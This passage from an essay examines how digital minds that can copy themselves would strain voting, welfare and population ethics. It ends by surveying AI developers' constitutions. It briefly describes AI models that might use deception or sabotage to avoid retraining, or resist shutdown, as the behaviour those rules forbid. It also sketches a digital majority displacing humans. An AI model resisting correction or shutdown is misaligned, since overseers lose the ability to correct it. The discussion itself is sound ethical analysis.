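Many philosophers deny that existing can be better for someone than never existing. On their view, a person who would exist under only one of the two policies has nothing at stake, so that person's angel has no reason to vote. Since most large policies change who will be born, the angels of nearly all future people would abstain, and the living would decide for them. If existing can be better for someone, merely possible people would instead outvote the living, so we would have to settle this difficult philosophical question to know whether they count.

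In another paper in Bowman's volume, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask what qualities a member of the electorate needs. If members get a say because a decision affects their interests, they must be able to feel or be conscious. A pig meets this condition and could have a representative, though farmers and vegans would choose different ones. An AI that felt nothing would not meet it, however intelligent it was. If members get a say because they have to obey the law, they may need to understand the law and judge whether its authority is legitimate, which an AI might be able to do but a pig can't.

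A looser version of the obedience test requires only that the law treat someone as a legal person. Legislators can give that status to almost anything, as New Zealand's parliament did with a river, so whoever wrote the law could choose who gets to vote.

### One person, a million votes

People who could copy their minds could change the electorate even faster. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked whether democracy could or should survive if this were possible. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect countries to change their constitutions so that elections don't go to whoever can afford the most "voting-clones".

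Suppose one party wins an election by 52 million votes to 48 million. A supporter of the losing party could have reversed the result by making 4,000,001 copies of herself. If each copy cost $10 to run on election day, this would have cost her about $40 million, less than some U.S. Senate candidates spend. A single mind whose copies doubled every week would outnumber all living humans after 33 weeks.

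Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might have to share their vote with their copies. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so nobody could gain votes by copying themselves. The rule seems fair while the copies still think alike, but less fair after twenty years of separate lives, when they might differ as much as sisters do. Each would still have only a thousandth of a vote, while an ordinary child gets a full vote on reaching adulthood.

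This is in tension with Shulman and Bostrom's test of fairness, which holds that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however each came into existence. They reply that we would accept similar limits on ourselves. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably ration births or make parents pay a deposit towards each child's needs. A limit on everyone who can reproduce that fast isn't prejudice against machines. But it would burden the copies more than it would most humans, who already have a vote of their own and might never want to copy themselves.

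Copying would affect public spending too. Suppose a government pays a basic income of $10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people. If 800 billion digital minds had an equal claim to the same budget, everyone would get about $99 a year. No human could live on that, though a digital mind might. The digital majority could also rewrite the laws on tax and property.

Digital minds might also think a thousand times faster than humans, so a law that expired after 20 years would seem to them to last 20,000 years. MacAskill suggests that laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But if that amount matched 20 years of a fast mind's experience, humans would have to vote on renewing the law about once a week.

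### Whether existing people may be phased out

A majority of digital minds might decide that humans use too many resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A utilitarian singleton would therefore choose the digital minds over the human.

People who already exist seem to have a claim that merely possible people lack. A woman who dies to make room for a digital mind loses the rest of her life, whereas nobody loses anything if the digital mind is never created. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this view by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of it would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

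A milder view gives extra weight to the interests of existing people, but this may not protect them. If a year of an existing person's life counted for ten times as much as a year of a new person's, the 120 extra years would still count for more. To be reliably protected, existing people would need a right that no amount of benefit to new people could outweigh.

Such a right would rule out killing people, and also letting prices rise until they couldn't afford to eat. It would less clearly rule out a gradual population decline in which everyone lived a full life but had few children or none. People who hoped their family, language or religion would continue would still lose something they cared about. They would have a stronger complaint if their rulers had planned the decline than if it had come from their own choices.

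Digital minds would have the same right once they existed, because it comes from existing, not from being human. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete "obsolete" minds and run newer editions on the same hardware. Humans couldn't consistently claim protection from replacement while deleting conscious minds with every software update. Humans have more freedom before they create digital minds. They can decide not to create beings whose needs would overwhelm their own, because beings that never exist don't have this right.

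Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise, similar to the trade between environmentalists and utilitarians. Humans would receive 0.01% of all resources and digital minds the rest. Ordinary humans might still find this more than 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be so much larger than today's. The bargain would be hard to keep once digital minds control nearly everything. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the bargain.

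### Approval by design

That majority would consent to the arrangement, but its creators would have made sure that it did. MacAskill expects future dictators to do the same, and thinks they wouldn't need to watch their subjects if they knew none would ever rebel. After East German workers rose against their government in 1953, the playwright Bertolt Brecht asked in a poem whether it wouldn't be easier for the government to dissolve the people and elect another, an option that a government able to design minds would have.

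We usually learn something from people's approval because they could have withheld it. Suppose we think a regime is equally likely to be good or bad, and that its subjects would approve of a good regime 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Their approval then raises the probability that the regime is good from 50% to 75%. If someone designed the subjects to approve in either case, their approval leaves the probability at 50%.

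MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning the systems. If he is right, a lack of complaints from the systems wouldn't show that they had nothing to complain about.

Approval might still matter for the subjects' own sake, since people who like their lives are better off than people who resent theirs. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a restaurant serves an animal that farmers have bred to want to be eaten. One diner is appalled, while another thinks this is better than eating an animal that would rather live. Both have a point, because nobody overrides the animal's wishes, but the farmers gave it those wishes for their customers' convenience.

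Rulers who design their subjects to approve of them can answer the complaint that they rule against their subjects' will, but that approval doesn't give them the right to rule. Consent gives a ruler authority only if the ruler didn't determine whether people would consent. Lewis's Conditioners could have won any election they held, but the result would only have reflected what they had designed the voters to want.

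Parents also influence whether their children will approve of them. Shulman and Bostrom note that we accept teaching children to respect their parents and their country's institutions, but that genetically engineering eggs or sperm to give children particular dispositions would probably be more controversial. One difference is that children often reject what they have learned. The approval of designed minds would carry more weight if their designers had left them able to reject the values they were given, told them about the alternatives, and acted on their objections, although the designers would still have chosen how likely those minds were to object.

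Approval would be better evidence if it also came from people whom the designers had no part in making. If one group eventually designed everybody, no such people would be left to ask. This is a good reason to consult the people alive beforehand, though they would still be deciding for everyone who came later.

### What AI developers do now

AI developers already write down the values they want their systems to have. These documents govern commercial products, and the companies can rewrite or withdraw them. Nobody has used one to lock in values for humanity.

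In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models and introduced it in *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing. If the people responsible for Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The company bases this on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for the model, and not on any special wisdom. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to avoid retraining.

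Anthropic also asks Claude models to comment on the constitution. It acknowledges that training on the document affects whether they endorse it, so it doesn't treat their endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Anthropic has promised to preserve the files that make up its released models for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. This would allow someone to run a retired model again, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

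Microsoft has drafted a similar document. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the company ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than break the rules to complete it. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. Like Anthropic, Microsoft writes the rules itself and decides when to change them.

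Some developers have consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that only about half of the ideas in the resulting list matched those in Anthropic's own principles at the time, and that the participants put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. An experimental model trained on the list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

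OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran a more international exercise in 2025. It asked roughly 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their rankings. *Collective alignment* reports that the participants mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI changed parts of the document where they disagreed, but rejected some of their preferences, such as allowing more political content aimed at particular audiences. In both exercises, the company running it chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, so the participants could only advise.
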